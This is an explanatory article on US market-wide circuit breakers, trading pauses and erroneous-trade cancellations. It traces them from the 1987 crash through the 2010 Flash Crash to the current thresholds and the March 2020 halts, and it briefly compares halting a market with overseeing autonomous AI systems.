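# Market-wide circuit breakers, trading halts and the cancellation of erroneous trades after the 2010 Flash Crash

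## How stock trading works, and the brakes that existed before 2010

In financial markets, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had its largest one-day percentage fall ever. Safeguards for individual stocks followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices dropped more than five percent and recovered within minutes. They are short automatic trading pauses, price bands around each stock's recent price, and fixed rules for cancelling trades at absurd prices. Two federal agencies oversee the system, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures.

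Nobody approves each stock trade before it takes effect. Software sends and matches orders far faster than a person can read them, so regulators rely on halting the whole market and, within limits, cancelling trades afterward. Operators of AI systems that act on their own face a similar choice between having a person approve each action beforehand and keeping the power to halt the system and undo its actions. The record of market halts and cancellations is evidence on that choice, and judging it requires some knowledge of how shares are traded.

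### The order book

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the unfilled bids (orders to buy) and offers (orders to sell). Most entries are limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will accept. A market order sets no price and trades immediately with the orders in the book, starting at the best price and moving on to worse ones. Market makers are firms that post bids and offers throughout the day and earn the difference between the two, so other traders don't have to wait for someone to trade with. A stock's liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell immediately without moving the price much.

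Suppose a fund sends a market order to sell 8,000 shares to venue A, an exchange with the bids below. The top three rows come from a worked example in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. The row below them is a one-cent bid.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares the order sells | Shares left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 | 500 | 7,500 |
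| $9.99 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| $9.97 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first 7,000 shares sell for just under $9.98 on average, about a quarter of one percent below the best bid. The last 1,000 sell for a penny each, so the stock's latest price is one cent although nothing has happened to the company. The one-cent bid is a stub quote, a price so remote that the market maker never expected to trade at it. Exchange rules required market makers to quote prices to buy and sell continuously, and in 2010 some exchanges let them meet that duty with stub quotes.

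Stop orders can turn one such sale into many. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* explains that a stop order becomes a market order once the stock reaches a price the investor has chosen. A shareholder who wants to limit a loss might place a sell stop at $9.98. In the example, the trades at $9.97 trigger it, and it reaches the book as a new market order just as the bids run out. That sale, at a still lower price, can then trigger another shareholder's stop.

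Some exchanges already guarded against this before 2010. Nasdaq cancelled any part of a market order that would execute below the best bid on any exchange by more than five percent or 25 cents, whichever was greater. BATS, another stock exchange, had the same rule with 50 cents in place of 25. For a $10 stock both limits were $9.50, so the last 1,000 shares in the example would not have sold. These collars applied only to market orders on the exchanges that had them.

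### One stock, many venues

A US stock trades on many venues at once, each with its own order book and rules, which is called fragmentation. The SEC, in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), counted 17 exchanges, up from eight in 2005 (plus Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006). Private systems, such as those of dealers who fill retail brokers' orders themselves, have regularly handled more than half of all volume since the end of 2024.

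Data feeds link these venues. A consolidated feed carries the best bid and offer of every exchange and the latest sales. The exchanges also sell their own feeds, which are faster and show orders below the best bid and above the best offer. The SEC estimates that a broker pays about $5.7 million a year in data and connection fees to reach every exchange. In January 2026 only 18 brokers sent orders directly to all 17 exchanges, but they handled about two thirds of the shares traded on those exchanges.

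The other link is the trade-through rule, which the SEC adopted in 2005 as Rule 611 of its Regulation NMS. A trade-through is a trade at a worse price than another venue is displaying, and the rule requires every venue to have procedures to prevent such trades. Suppose that in the example venue B bids $9.99 for 2,000 shares, venue C bids $9.98 for 400 and venue D bids $9.97 for 200. Venue A may not sell the fund's shares for a penny while those bids stand. A broker who splits the order across the venues sells 500 shares at $10.00, 3,500 at $9.99, 400 at $9.98 and the remaining 3,600 at $9.97, which is still far above the stub quote.

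So a fragmented market can absorb a large order as well as a single book could, as long as the links between exchanges work. But the rule protects only the best bid and offer on each exchange, not the orders at worse prices behind them. Its "self-help" exception also lets an exchange ignore another that repeatedly takes more than a second to answer an order. If venue A stopped routing orders to B under this exception, A's sellers could not reach B's 2,000 bids.

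In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that fast automated routing has made it unnecessary and that it helps keep surplus exchanges in business. Gayed (2026) reported in October, in the investor newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. The E-mini S&P 500 future tracks an index of 500 large US companies. Unlike US stocks, it trades on only one exchange, the CME in Chicago, in one order book, so the CME can halt trading in it on its own. The stock and futures markets still move together, because many firms trade in both and buy in one when they sell in the other.

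### Execution and settlement

When two orders match, the trade is executed, which fixes its price and amount. The shares are exchanged for money later, at settlement. In 1987 settlement took five business days. US regulators cut this to three in the 1990s, to two in 2017 and to one on 28 May 2024, so a trade on Monday now normally settles on Tuesday.

A trade is easier to undo before settlement, when cancelling it only means deleting the buyer's promise to pay and the seller's promise to deliver the shares. After settlement, somebody has to hand back shares and money. Even an early cancellation doesn't reverse anything the buyer has already done because of the purchase, such as reselling the shares.

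### Three kinds of brake

The tools that regulators and exchanges use differ in what they do to trading:

- A halt stops it. A market-wide circuit breaker halts all stocks, and a trading pause halts one.
- A price band lets trading go on, but only at prices between an upper and a lower limit.
- A cancellation acts after the trade and voids it.

Before 2010, US stocks had no common price band and no common trading pause for sudden price moves. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism for slowing trading, the liquidity replenishment point. If a stock had last traded at $20 and its allowance was 40 cents, an order that would push the price to $19.60 or $20.40 switched the stock from automatic to manual trading while a market maker looked for more orders. This often took a fraction of a second, but in volatile markets it took a minute or more. Other venues kept trading the stock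 in the meantime. The CFTC and SEC reported that some market participants thought the slowdown brought in buyers, while others thought it drove sell orders to venues with fewer bids. For futures, the CME had stop logic, which pauses trading in a contract when triggered stop orders would push its price too far.

Exchanges cancelled trades under their rules for clearly erroneous trades, which were based on the idea that a wildly wrong price shows that buyer and seller never truly agreed. An exchange could consider cancelling a trade if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10 percent for a stock under $25, 5 percent for one between $25 and $50, and 3 percent for one above $50. The penny sales in the example would have qualified easily, but the exchange did not have to cancel them, so a trader who had just sold at a penny could not know whether the sale would stand. In deciding,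 the exchange could weigh the news, the volume and the state of the wider market. When an error affected several exchanges, they could agree on a higher percentage, but each still made its own decision.

### From the 1987 crash to the first halt

Market-wide circuit breakers are older than any of these electronic safeguards and were a response to the crash of October 1987. On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, after losing 6 percent two weeks earlier and 9 percent the week before. Orders overwhelmed the exchanges' systems, and reports of prices and trades ran late. By the middle of Tuesday, heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating with one another. Rumours spread that some clearinghouses, the bodies that guarantee trades until settlement, were in difficulty. Prices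 rallied that afternoon.

A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury Secretary, reported in January 1988. The Brady report argued that the market had halted anyway, in the worst possible manner, and that it was better to agree on halts beforehand than to wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". When the SEC approved the first circuit breaker rules, it stated explicitly that they were not meant to keep prices from reaching new levels.

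Under rules the exchanges adopted in October 1988, a fall of 250 points in the Dow from the previous day's close would halt trading in stocks, options and index futures for one hour, and a fall of 400 points would halt it for two. At the time, these were declines of about 12 and 19 percent. Because the thresholds were fixed in points, rising share prices had reduced them to 4.5 and 7 percent by July 1996. Regulators pressed for higher thresholds. The exchanges halved the length of the halts in 1996 and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, which were still far below the original levels in percentage terms.

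The circuit breakers were tested on 27 October 1997, amid turmoil in Asian markets. Shortly before 2 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point threshold, then regained about 70 points. At 2:36 p.m. it reached the threshold, down 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. By 3:30 the Dow had lost 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. Because that halt ran past the normal 4 p.m. close, trading ended for the day. The next morning prices fell further before the Dow rallied to finish 4.7 percent up.

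Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brings together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers had no serious shortage of cash, and most waited out the first halt. When trading resumed, half of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE were open within two minutes, compared with six minutes on an ordinary morning four days earlier.

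The early close did more harm. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), based partly on interviews with the most active firms, found that one firm had lost over $1 million on an option position it could not close out in time. It warned of far larger losses if this had happened on a day when many options expired. Some selling also seems to have moved into futures, where orders executed faster, with stock prices following futures prices down. The Working Group's staff also looked for a magnet effect, the supposed tendency of a known limit to pull prices towards it. They found no clear sign of it before the first halt and some sign before the second, but cautioned that a single day could not settle the question.

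Many of the traders the SEC interviewed thought such halts were inherently counterproductive. Officials responsible for retail investors and for risk management mostly wanted to keep them, but with much higher thresholds. The day's events did not settle the disagreement, because SEC staff considered the fall too small to be a true test. They did show the problem with failing to keep a threshold up to date.

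In April 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers for a halt to falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the NYSE began recalculating the equivalent number of points every quarter. A 10 percent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading, so that the market could close normally. These rules were still in force on 6 May 2010, when the steepest part of the fall began just after 2:30 p.m.

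## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell all morning on news of the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. Over the next 15 minutes or so it dropped to roughly 1,000 points, or 9 percent, below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. It regained most of that loss within about 20 minutes.

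The staffs of the CFTC and SEC published their final report on the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010. They described two separate shortages of buyers, one in the E-mini future and one in individual stocks. The shortage in the future ended shortly after 2:45 p.m., but some stocks reached their lowest prices only after the future had begun to recover. The future traded on a single exchange, which paused it for five seconds, while the stocks traded on many venues with no common pause.

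### A program to sell 75,000 futures

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It sold the futures to hedge a large portfolio of shares, because a seller of futures gains when the index falls, which makes up for part of the loss on the shares. The company chose to sell through a computer program rather than ask a dealer to handle the sale or have its own traders enter the orders by hand. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.

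The method of selling mattered as much as the size of the sale. The last time the same company sold this many contracts, it combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Tying the speed of selling to volume is dangerous when volume rises for reasons other than an increase in buyers. According to figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), traders exchanged about 74,000 E-mini contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 276,000 in the five minutes from 2:45. A program that sells 9 percent of volume would sell about 1,300 contracts a minute at the earlier pace and nearly 5,000 at the later one.

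Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold many contracts for long. They bought some of the first contracts the fund sold and built up a position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price of the future fell about 3 percent. Then they mostly traded with one another. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, for a net gain of only about 200 contracts. The fund's program did not distinguish this trading from other volume, so it sold faster.

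The fall spread to shares through firms that trade in both markets. They bought the cheap futures while selling individual stocks or shares in SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY fell about 3 percent in the same four minutes.

By 2:45:28, bids in the E-mini order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. Trading had averaged about 920 contracts a second over those five minutes, so the remaining bids equaled little more than one second's trading. The price stood at 1,056 points, its low for the day.

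The CME's checks on individual orders couldn't have caught the problem, which lay in the total size and speed of the fund's orders. The CME capped each E-mini order at 2,000 contracts and rejected offers more than 12 points below the last price, but the fund's orders were small and sensibly priced.

### How stop logic works

Under its stop logic, the CME stops matching orders in a contract if the stop orders triggered by the latest price would trade outside the "no-bust range". This is the range around the current price within which the exchange normally lets trades stand. For the E-mini in 2010, it was six index points either way, a little over half a percent of the price.

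Suppose a trade at 1,060 triggers a batch of sell stops, but so few bids remain that filling the batch would take the price down to 1,050. Those trades could set off further stops, so the safeguard puts the contract into a "reserve state", in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders but nothing trades. The pause lasted five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 seconds for other contracts. Trading then restarts with the same auction that opens each trading day, in which the exchange collects the waiting orders and executes them at a single price.

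On 6 May the pause lasted from 2:45:28 to 2:45:33. The future's price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes or so after it, while prices were climbing. By 3:08 the future was back near its level before the plunge.

### Did the pause end the crash?

In a press release the day after the staffs' final report, CME Group credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The company had an interest in this reading because it ran the market and was urging regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The staffs more modestly wrote that selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew during the five seconds, and concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

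The low of the day and the start of the pause fall in the same second partly because of how stop logic works. It acts when the price is about to drop sharply, so in a falling market a pause will usually begin at or near the lowest price so far. It is more informative that the price did not go on to a new low when trading resumed, even though the fund still had more than half of its contracts to sell and was about to sell them faster than before.

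The future might have recovered without the pause, perhaps a few seconds later and a few points lower. It had lost about 5 percent in a few minutes without any news to justify the fall, and that may have been enough to attract buyers. SPY had no pause and still turned at about the same moment. The calm in futures may have spread to shares, which normally follow them, or buyers may have been returning to both markets on their own. Either would have produced the same prices on 6 May, so that day's prices can't show which explanation is right.

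Earlier pauses could help show how they affect prices. According to CFTC and SEC staff, stop logic had paused the E-mini several times in the years before, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, when conditions looked similar. A proper test would compare price movements after each of those pauses with those after equally steep falls that narrowly missed triggering one. Even a much longer pause may not stop a fall, since the Dow kept falling after a 30-minute halt in 1997.

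There are good reasons to think that a five-second pause could help. Although five seconds is too short for a fund manager to consult anyone, it is a long time for a computer. Before the pause, sellers were using up bids faster than other traders were replacing them. During the pause, new bids could accumulate because no one could trade with them. The pause also broke the chain of stop orders, because there were no new prices to trigger them. The auction then let waiting sell orders meet all the waiting bids at once, instead of pushing the price down one bid at a time.

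The five-second pause could help prices recover only if buyers were ready to return within seconds. On 6 May they were, because the shares were worth about as much as they had been at 2:30 p.m. If investors had learned of a real disaster, the same pause would only have delayed the fall by five seconds. Stop logic almost certainly interrupted the chain of stop orders, because pausing trading does that mechanically. It plausibly caused the recovery too, but one event can't establish that.

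### Why single stocks kept falling

Most stocks came through the afternoon with ordinary losses. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that about 86 percent of securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their price at 2:40. The rest did worse, and some did absurdly badly. Between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. CME Group published the times for three large companies:

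| Security | NYSE slow mode began | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini future (CME) | does not apply | 1,056 points | 2:45:28 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |

Accenture sold for a penny almost two and a half minutes after the future had turned.

According to the staffs, the most important reason was that many of the market makers that normally bid for these stocks had built pauses into their trading systems, which stopped when prices moved more than a preset amount. People at these firms then had to decide whether to restart. They told the staffs that they had worried about whether the prices on their screens were real, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of their trades but not the offsetting ones. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard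 about yet. A significant number stayed out of the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but, with volume up almost tenfold, could follow only a few stocks.

Each of these pauses made sense for the firm that used it, but together they made the crash worse because they removed buyers while everyone else could still sell. The CME's pause applied to buyers and sellers alike and ended for all of them at the same moment.

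Meanwhile, dealers who usually fill small investors' orders themselves began passing most of them to the exchanges, where the sell orders competed for the few bids left. Many of these were stop orders that the falling prices had just triggered.

#### The NYSE's slow mode

The NYSE's liquidity replenishment points, which switched a stock to manual trading after a sharp move, may have worsened the shortage of liquidity by cutting automatic orders off from the largest order book. Suppose a stock has been trading at $20. The NYSE has bids for 5,000 shares at $19.55. All other venues together have bids for 800 shares at $19.50 and 200 at $19.00, and below those only a one-cent stub quote. A market order to sell 1,500 shares would normally fill on the NYSE at $19.55. If the NYSE has switched to manual trading and the order goes to the other venues instead, the last 500 shares reach the one-cent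 stub quote.

If the NYSE is trading normally, the whole 1,500-share market order sells there at $19.55. But if the stock has just fallen by the 40 cents allowed, the NYSE is in slow mode, and no one can trade immediately with its 5,000 bids. The trade-through rule protects only quotes that are available automatically and at once, so other venues can trade at lower prices. The order then sells 800 shares at $19.50, 200 at $19.00 and the last 500 at a penny, an average of less than $13 a share. The seller might have received $19.55 a minute later, but a market order executes immediately. The one-cent trade can also trigger every sell stop in the stock.

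CME Group blamed this kind of rerouting for what happened to the three companies in the table. This fits the times for Procter & Gamble and Accenture, which each reached their lows between one and two minutes after the NYSE slowed down trading in their shares. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before its slow mode began, so the slowdown can't have caused it.

The slow mode also can't explain most of the worst cases, though it probably hurt some NYSE stocks. About 70 percent of the securities whose prices fell by 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds that trade like stocks. Almost all of these ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange under the same owner, and Arca did not use the slow mode.

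#### Self-help and late data

In the minutes before 2:40, two other exchanges declared "self-help" against Arca and stopped sending it orders because it was responding too slowly. Arca was the main market for ETFs, so losing access to its bids could have hurt them more than other securities. The CFTC and SEC staffs raised this possibility in May 2010 but also found that the severe falls in ETFs mostly came after the drop in the broad market. The two exchanges had cut the link several minutes earlier, when ETF prices were still close to normal. Self-help was therefore at most a contributing cause, because it had already made Arca's bids harder to reach when bids elsewhere disappeared.

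Quotes for some NYSE stocks also reached the consolidated feed several seconds late. A broker relying on that feed could send an order to a bid that no longer existed. Firms that compared the feed with the exchanges' faster private feeds saw two different prices for the same stock, which gave them another reason to suspect their data and stop trading.

#### Trades at a penny and at $100,000

Once the real bids had gone, market orders to sell were executed against stub quotes. A few market orders to buy were likewise executed against market makers' offers as high as $100,000. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that short sales, in which the seller has borrowed the shares or has yet to obtain them, made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90 percent between 2:50 and 2:55. These were not necessarily bets on a further fall, because a dealer also makes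 a short sale when it sells on an exchange before buying the shares from its own customer.

By about 3 p.m. most securities were trading at reasonable prices again, though no one had paused the stock market. Prices recovered as people at each firm checked their data and turned their systems back on, which took several minutes longer than the futures market needed to recover.

### The dispute over causes

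The staffs treated the fund's sale as the event that started the crash. CME Group disagreed, pointing out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply, the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising, and prices had been falling before it started selling.

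The last two points are strong. The sale continued at a faster pace during the recovery, so it can't have caused the crash by itself. The state of the market at 2:45 must have mattered too, and bids in the E-mini had already shrunk by more than half before the program began.

The percentages of volume are weaker evidence because much of that volume came from traders who bought contracts and resold them seconds later, leaving their net holdings unchanged, whereas the fund only sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while those who wanted to increase their holdings bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. The fund's 35,000 contracts exceeded this gap of about 30,000 but made up less than half of the net selling.

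#### High-frequency traders

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, and the best evidence on them comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*. They had records of every trade in the June E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. They picked out the accounts that traded heavily on the first three days but kept returning to small positions, and divided these into high-frequency traders, who accounted for much more of the trading, and slower market makers. They then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and whether that relationship changed during the crash.

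The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change during the crash, but the market makers' did. This is evidence against the theories that high-frequency programs malfunctioned or stopped trading futures when they were most needed.

High-frequency traders may still have done harm. Ordinary market makers tended to buy when the price fell, which slows a fall, but high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. On the three normal days, when they were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. They also took a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at each price, just before the price moved up. Traders who buy and sell this way are little help to a seller who needs someone to buy and hold 75,000 contracts.

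Neither group could have held them anyway. Their combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days. Kirilenko and colleagues link this to theories in which it is expensive for market makers to always be ready for a huge sale. In these theories, market makers keep only enough capacity for normal days, so when a bigger sale comes, the price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

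The study covers one contract over four days and only one crash. It is also not a fully independent check on the staffs' account, because the staffs had used an early version of the study and Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC.

#### Broken links between markets

The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the link between futures and shares. Firms that trade both the E-mini and SPY normally let buyers of shares help absorb a large sale of futures. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's own trades and argued that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If so, the fund was selling into the E-mini market alone, which was much smaller than the two markets combined.

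Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund's orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately. The market data company Nanex had argued that the fund only made offers that waited for a buyer, which would make it hard to blame for driving the price down.

Their explanation and the staffs' can both be true. The fund's sale was large enough to need buyers from both markets, and the crash became severe when one market became hard to reach. Their explanation also fits what happened to ETFs, since Ananth Madhavan found that those that fell to stub-quote prices had unusually fragmented trading.

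The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found warning signs hours earlier. Their measure of how one-sided trading is, and therefore how likely market makers are to lose money to better-informed traders, was abnormally high well before the fund began to sell. If market makers noticed this, that would help explain why so few bids were left by 2:30.

#### Navinder Sarao

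In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London, at the request of US prosecutors. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A large block of fake sell orders makes it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders lower their prices. The CFTC said Sarao's program had kept close to $200 million of such orders in the E-mini book for more than two hours on 6 May, moving them to keep them slightly above the current price. Prosecutors said these orders at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

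His plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days when nothing unusual happened. He may well have contributed by scaring off buyers earlier in the afternoon. But the market would have been thin when the fund sold even without him, because the bad news from Europe was also driving buyers away.

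The most convincing account is that bids were scarce, a very large seller ignored price, and the firms that usually connect buyers with sellers could not hold what it sold. How much each cause contributed is still disputed.

### The trade-through rule in 2026

On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose repealing the trade-through rule (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). Only three of the five seats on the commission were filled, all by Republicans. The chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner when the SEC adopted it in 2005. The proposal would also end Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to prevent quotes that match or overlap those of other exchanges, such as a bid of $10.02 on one exchange when another offers the stock at $10.01.

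Opponents worry about the national best bid and offer, the highest bid and lowest offer on any exchange, which brokers use to judge whether a customer got a fair price. In September, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) reported calls for the SEC to protect it. The rule was still in force in early December. In October, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that changes could come in early 2027. According to Gayed, the SEC also plans to decide then on exchange access fees, the minimum price step and the sale of market data.

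The crash offers evidence both for and against repealing the order protection rule. The SEC's case for repeal relies on automated routing, which on 6 May depended on late data feeds and on market makers that had shut down. But the rule didn't prevent the penny trades either, because it did not cover quotes in slow mode or exchanges under self-help, and the best bids it did protect were soon gone.

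## Halting the whole market

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent threshold for a market-wide halt. A 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. After that time only a 20 percent fall could have triggered a halt, and it would have closed the market until the next morning.

In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds on a trial basis. Trading halted under them four times in March 2020, and the SEC made the thresholds permanent in 2022.

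### The present rule

The US rule compares the S&P 500 with its closing value on the previous trading day. It applies during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and has three levels:

- At Level 1, a fall of 7 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading in all stocks and stock options for 15 minutes.
- At Level 2, a fall of 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for another 15 minutes.
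- At Level 3, a fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day.

On Friday 4 December 2026 the index closed at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That figure fixes the trigger points for Monday 7 December:

| Level | Fall | Calculation | Trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|
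| 1 | 7% | 7,297.07 × 0.93 | 6,786.28 |
| 2 | 13% | 7,297.07 × 0.87 | 6,348.45 |
| 3 | 20% | 7,297.07 × 0.80 | 5,837.66 |

If the index falls to 6,786.28 at 11:00 on Monday morning, trading stops until 11:15. If the index then climbs to 6,900 and drops through 6,786.28 again, trading continues, because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day. A fall to 6,348.45 at 2:00 p.m. stops trading until 2:15, but the same fall at 3:30 p.m. doesn't stop trading. If the index touches 5,837.66, even a minute before the close, trading stops for the rest of the day.

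### What changed in 2012

The SEC wanted thresholds that suited fast electronic trading, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). It changed nearly every part of the rule:

| | 1998 rules | 2012 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow (30 companies) | S&P 500 |
| Thresholds | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% |
| Recalculation | every quarter, from the previous month's average close | every day, from the previous close |
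| Halt at Level 1 | one hour, or 30 minutes after 2:00 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Halt at Level 2 | two hours, one hour after 1:00 p.m., or the rest of the day after 2:00 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Latest time for a Level 1 halt | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |

The new rule would have stopped trading in all stocks at about 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, because the S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent at its lowest that afternoon. This would have prevented the sale of Accenture shares for a penny at 2:47. The futures market began to recover in the same minute that the halt would have started, and the halt would have delayed that recovery until 3 p.m.

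### Choices and their costs

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) presents the exchanges' review of each part of the design after the halts of 2020.

The group compared the S&P 500 with eight alternatives, including the Dow, broader indexes of up to 3,500 stocks, the E-mini future and SPY. Futures and funds trade constantly, so their prices are always up to date, but a single large order can move them much more easily than an average of 500 stocks. On 21 December 2020 a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar jump downward on a bad day might halt every stock in the country by mistake.

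The broader indexes contain many smaller stocks, which are more likely to be in a trading pause or to open without a trade, and a stock that isn't trading contributes an old price to the index. The S&P 500 has this weakness to a lesser degree. If many of its members stopped trading during a crash, the index would fall more slowly than the market. Using the S&P 500 also means depending on one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, to calculate it. The company does this in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but there was no fully independent backup when the group reported, and the group called this a single point of failure. The company said it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

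Measuring from the previous close lets everyone work out the fixed thresholds the evening before. It also means that the rule ignores how far the index has fallen from its high that day. If the index rises 3 percent in the morning and then loses 9 percent from that high, it's only about 6 percent below the previous close, and trading continues. The index could also fall 6.9 percent on each of two consecutive days, more than 13 percent in total, without a halt. But a fall caused by overnight news counts in full, so trading can halt almost as soon as the market opens.

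Some of the people who reviewed the rule in 2020 were concerned about halts near the opening. They considered starting the rule at 9:45, setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, or treating an overnight fall in futures as if it had already triggered Level 1. They rejected all three because the first minutes of the day are often the most volatile, and serious news could arrive at 9:29, just before the open.

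The length of a halt is a compromise between giving people time to think and trapping those who need to sell. Exchanges have cut it repeatedly as their systems have become faster, from an hour in 1988 to 15 minutes. The 3:25 cut-off leaves time to trade after a halt, since one that starts just before 3:25 ends just before 3:40, 20 minutes before the close. In October 1997, the second halt ended trading for the day. But after 3:25, a fall of 7 percent or more does not halt the whole market unless it reaches 20 percent.

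The US rule also sets no minimum time that the index has to stay below a threshold. South Korea's rule requires the fall to last more than a minute, as it did when the exchange halted its market on 28 July 2026 (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The US rule takes effect sooner but protects less against a momentary error in the index.

### Stopping stocks, options and futures together

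Each morning the operator of a consolidated data feed calculates the three trigger points. From 9:30 it receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second. When a value reaches a trigger point, the operator's software sends a message to the exchanges. Each stock's main listing exchange then sends out a halt notice for that stock. The options exchanges also have to stop, since a halt in stocks alone would push sellers into futures and options, as seems to have happened in 1997.

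According to the MWCB Working Group, the futures exchange CME did not receive the stock market's data feed in 2020. Its staff listened to a conference call that the NYSE opened whenever a halt looked likely, and stopped futures trading by hand when they heard that the index had fallen 7 percent. This took about a minute each time.

In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breakers halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 options series, but some trades still went through. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the data feed after the halts had begun. At CME, about 4,400 contracts traded before staff had stopped the market, and CME let them stand. These trades were few compared with a normal day's, but they happened even though the exchanges rehearse the halts several times a year.

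### The four halts of March 2020

By early March the spread of Covid-19 had made share prices extremely volatile. Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March the news about the virus got worse, and oil prices collapsed after Saudi Arabia announced that it would pump more. On Monday the S&P 500 reached Level 1 within five minutes of the opening. It did so again within five minutes on Thursday 12 March, after health authorities declared a pandemic. The following Monday, a day after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero, the index reached Level 1 one second after the opening. The fourth halt, on Wednesday 18 March, was the only one in the middle of the day, about two hours after prices began to slide.

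| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
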